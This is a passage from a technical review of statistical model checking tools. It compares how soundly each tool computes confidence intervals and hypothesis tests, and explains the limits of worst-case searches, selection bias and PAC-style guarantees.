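| MODES, earlier version | Okamoto (sound) | Chen (unproven) |
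| SMC Storm | none | Chen (unproven) |
| MultiVeSta | none | normal, rechecked after each run (unsound) |
| HYPEG | none | Student's t, rechecked after each run (unsound) |
| FIG | Wilson (unsound) | Student's t, rechecked after each run (unsound) |
| Prism | Student's t (unsound) | Student's t, rechecked after each run (unsound) |

The normal, Wilson and Student's t intervals all approximate the distribution of the results by a bell curve. Chen's method passed every numerical check in the audit, but nobody has proved that it always works.

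PlasmaLab is the only tool with a sound default in both columns, but this requires more runs. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 18,445 runs and the Clopper-Pearson interval at most 9,701. At the 1% risk that PlasmaLab's developers used in their experiments, the figures are 26,492 and about 16,700. Okamoto's bound is very cautious. In the audit's example, its coverage was above 98% at every true probability when the target was 90%. Budde and colleagues advise against ever using it to estimate probabilities, and their own tool, MODES, now uses Clopper-Pearson by default.

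Clopper-Pearson is sound in one column and unsound in the other because its guarantee holds for a number of runs chosen in advance. If a tool recalculates the interval after every run and stops as soon as it is narrow enough, the number of runs depends on the results. The interval is narrowest when the proportion of hits is close to 0 or 1, so the tool is more likely to stop just after a chance streak of hits or misses has pushed the proportion to an extreme. MODES avoids this by calculating the number of runs beforehand for the worst case, a proportion of one half.

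The audit also measured how far the unsound methods fall short in practice, using 44 benchmark problems that ask for an average, such as the time a network protocol needs to elect a leader. For each problem and method, MODES repeated the analysis 5,000 times and counted how often the 95% interval contained the reference value. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the normal interval's coverage was below 95% on 31 problems. Some of these shortfalls are due to chance, but 10 are statistically clear, and the lowest coverage was 91%. The version that rechecks after each run had clear shortfalls on 16 problems, and its coverage fell to 72% on one of them. The sound methods never fell short, but the one that fixes the error in advance took more than ten minutes on 39 problems.

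Much worse cases are easy to construct. In one small model, a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning a large reward, and the true average reward is 1. In 61% of analyses of 500 runs, no run earns the reward, and the tool reports an average of zero with no uncertainty. The measured coverage was therefore 39%. Badly tuned importance sampling fails in the same way. Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for such rare-event methods to future work.

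When the true probability is very close to the threshold, a threshold test risks a wrong conclusion, no conclusion, or a very long calculation. In *Hypothesis testing for statistical model checking*, de Boer, Reijsbergen and Scheinhardt classify the tests by which of these they risk. Wald's test risks a wrong conclusion, but only inside the indifference region, so it counts as sound in the audit.

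PlasmaLab's smart hypothesis testing weakens that guarantee. In the pseudocode that D'Argenio and colleagues published, every halving round, and every repeat of the search with a larger budget, restarts its tests with the full risk limit. The risks add up, so the theory supports only a 10% limit for a search that makes ten such tests at 1% each. The actual risk is probably much lower, but a user who needs a 1% limit for the whole search should divide that 1% among the tests.

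### Three claims about a returned starting state

Even a sound interval covers only the quantity that the runs estimate. Many of the audit's benchmarks leave some choices open, and MODES made those choices uniformly at random. Its intervals therefore correctly describe an average over the choices rather than the worst case.

Suppose a search on the sharpest test peak returns a starting point, and 2,600 of 10,000 new runs from it are hits. An engineer might want to conclude any of the following:

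- **The returned state has a hitting probability of about 0.26.** The new runs support this directly. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval goes from 0.251 to 0.269, and anyone with the simulator can repeat the check.
- **The worst-case hitting probability is at least 0.251.** This follows, because the worst state is at least as bad as any particular state.
- **The worst-case hitting probability is at most some number close to 0.26.** Nothing in the runs supports this. The true maximum is 0.3, and it would be just as consistent with the data if a spike of 0.9 stood elsewhere in the square.

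Only an upper bound on the worst case justifies calling a system safe. If the requirement is that the hitting probability never exceeds 0.1, the search has shown that the system violates it. The same result does not establish whether the system meets a limit of 0.28.

In smart sampling, the confidence applies only to the schedulers that the tool drew. D'Argenio and colleagues write that the bounds "imply nothing about how close they are to the true optima", and they list a confidence statement about the optimum itself as an open problem. In an outside assessment, *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) also conclude that sampling schedulers gives one-sided bounds and comes close to the optimum only if good strategies are common.

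HooVer's regret bound limits the average gap, over many searches, between the hitting probability of the returned state and the true maximum. The theorem leaves a constant in the bound unspecified, so the bound doesn't give a number that can be added to the estimate to get an upper limit on the maximum. It also depends on the smoothness parameters ν and ρ, whose best values Musavi and colleagues describe as generally unknown. They believe that inferring them for a given system would be hard, although engineers often know limits on them for physical processes. They could not measure the regret on the larger driving models because the true maximum is unknown. Their plots for these models show the hitting probability of the returned state, which is enough to compare two tools but not to certify a car.

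### The winner looks worse than it is

Even the estimate for the returned state can be wrong if it comes from the runs that the search used to choose that state. Suppose a tool tries 1,000 starting states with 100 runs each, and every state has a true hitting probability of 0.10. The state with the most hits will have about 21 on average, so the tool would report a worst case of about 0.21, twice the true value. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 21 hits in 100 runs goes from 0.13 to 0.30, which excludes the true value. The interval is valid for a state chosen before the runs, but here the tool used the runs to choose the state.

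To correct this, the tool can widen every candidate's interval enough for all 1,000 to be right at once, but it then needs many more runs for the same precision. Or it can ignore the old runs and make new ones from the winning candidate alone. With 1,000 new runs, the state in the example would have about 100 hits.

PlasmaLab combines the two. It resets the counts in every halving round, so the lucky runs that got a candidate through one cut do not count towards its next estimate. In the final round it makes enough runs to limit the risk that any remaining estimate is more than ε too high. Only the small upward bias seen in the virus and gossip models remains. D'Argenio and colleagues mention that the tool could reuse runs from earlier rounds, which would save little. Doing so would also bring back the bias from lucky runs, because the reused runs decided which candidates survived.

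HooVer's final stage removes the search's bias by making new runs from each of the four states the search returns. Reporting the highest of the four estimates then introduces a small upward bias. If all four states had a true hitting probability of 0.3 and the tool made 26,000 runs from each, the reported value would be too high by about 0.003 on average. An engineer who wants a confidence interval without this bias can make another set of runs from the selected state.

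### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tool makes 100,000 runs, each from its own random starting state, and none is a hit. If a fraction g of the starting states is dangerous and a run from each of these hits with probability q, the expected number of hits is at least 100,000 × g × q. At 95% confidence, g × q is then below about 3 in 100,000. D'Argenio and colleagues note that the number of runs in smart sampling supports a confidence statement about the same product, where g is the fraction of schedulers that are near-optimal.

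A search that finds no unsafe state is weak evidence of safety. The result would fit a crash probability of 50% from one starting state in 20,000, or 100% from one in 40,000. It rules out even less if the tool concentrates its runs on fewer starting states, as both PlasmaLab and HooVer do.

Assuming a limit on how fast the hitting probability can change makes the evidence much stronger. Suppose the engineer knows that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, which is true of the smoothest test peak, and divides the square into 15 × 15 smaller squares. No point is more than 0.05 from the centre of its smaller square, so its hitting probability is at most 0.05 above the centre's. If 164 runs from every centre, 36,900 in total, produce no hits, then with 95% confidence the hitting probability is below 0.05 at every centre and below 0.1 everywhere in the square.

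This argument requires more regions and runs when the function can be steeper. The sharpest test peak changes by up to 15 per unit of distance, so ruling out such peaks would take 213 × 213 squares and about 12 million runs. In eight dimensions, even a limit of 1 requires about 500 billion regions. In the early driving models, no limit on steepness holds, because the hitting probability jumps whenever the gap between the cars crosses a whole number. An engineer who knows where the jumps are could still test each block separately.

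HooVer already makes such an assumption, since its allowance νρ^h limits how much the hitting probability can vary within a region. In the one-dimensional example with five splits, ν and ρ matched the function, so the highest remaining estimate, 0.96, was a valid upper bound on the true worst case of 0.8, apart from a small risk from sampling noise. HooVer doesn't output these estimates, and with its default settings they would often be too low. A user who can justify values for ν and ρ could get an upper bound from the search with almost no extra computation.

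### Methods with guarantees on both sides

Other researchers get an upper bound by using more information from the simulator than whether a run hit or missed. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, describe tools that record every step of a run and estimate an interval for the probability of each transition. The tools use these intervals to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the maximum hitting probability.

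The two-car model shows why this works. Suppose the tool's model specifies that the follower behaves one way at gaps above 3 units and another way at smaller gaps, but leaves the probability of cruising unknown in both cases. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate both probabilities to within 0.01. Plugging in the ends of the intervals gives a probability between 0.46 and 0.56 of a collision within 30 steps from a gap of 18.5, and the true value is 0.51. The same two estimates give bounds for every other starting position, including those the tool never tried, so it cannot miss a dangerous state just because it did not sample it.

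The guarantee holds only if the system has a finite number of states and the tool can observe them, choose actions and restart the simulation. The tool must also be given either the set of possible transitions or a lower limit on the probability of any transition that can occur. Without either piece of information, Kueffner and colleagues explain, no method can give a guarantee over an unlimited number of steps. For example, if a coin has shown only tails so far, its chance of eventually showing heads could be 0 if heads is impossible, or 1 if heads is merely very unlikely. This is less of a problem over a fixed number of steps, because an extremely unlikely transition will probably not occur in that time.

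These methods also need memory for every transition, which rules out models as large as the one with six tourists. For continuous positions, the user has to group nearby states and bound the resulting error, which again requires an assumption about smoothness.

Most earlier tools of this kind had a flaw in their proofs. They sample, calculate the bounds, and take more samples if the bounds are too far apart, using the whole risk limit each time. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". If a tool checks a 95% interval ten times, at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%. Their remedy is a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, however long the sampling continues. Even with this correction, their tool needed on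 average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best one.

For a true black box with continuous states, researchers have mostly settled for a weaker promise, which covers all but a small share of the starting states. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*, fit a simple model to recorded runs and prove that its predictions, plus a margin, hold for all but a fraction ε of the inputs. With m adjustable quantities in the fit and a risk β that the guarantee fails, this takes about

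(2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + m)

samples. For ε = 0.001 and m = 10, a risk of 1% requires about 29,000 samples and a risk of one in ten billion about 66,000. Confidence is cheap here, but halving the excluded share doubles the number of samples. The proof assumes measurements without noise and a known distribution from which the inputs come.

*PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of guarantee to systems with chance events. With a chosen confidence, all but a small share of the safe states have at least a given probability of still being safe one step later. Wu and colleagues write that a stronger guarantee, over many steps and all states, is generally infeasible without prior knowledge such as a limit on how fast the system's behaviour can change. The excluded states can be the dangerous ones. If 0.1% of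 the states are excluded, they can include the whole half-height disc of the sharpest test peak, which covers about 0.07% of the square.
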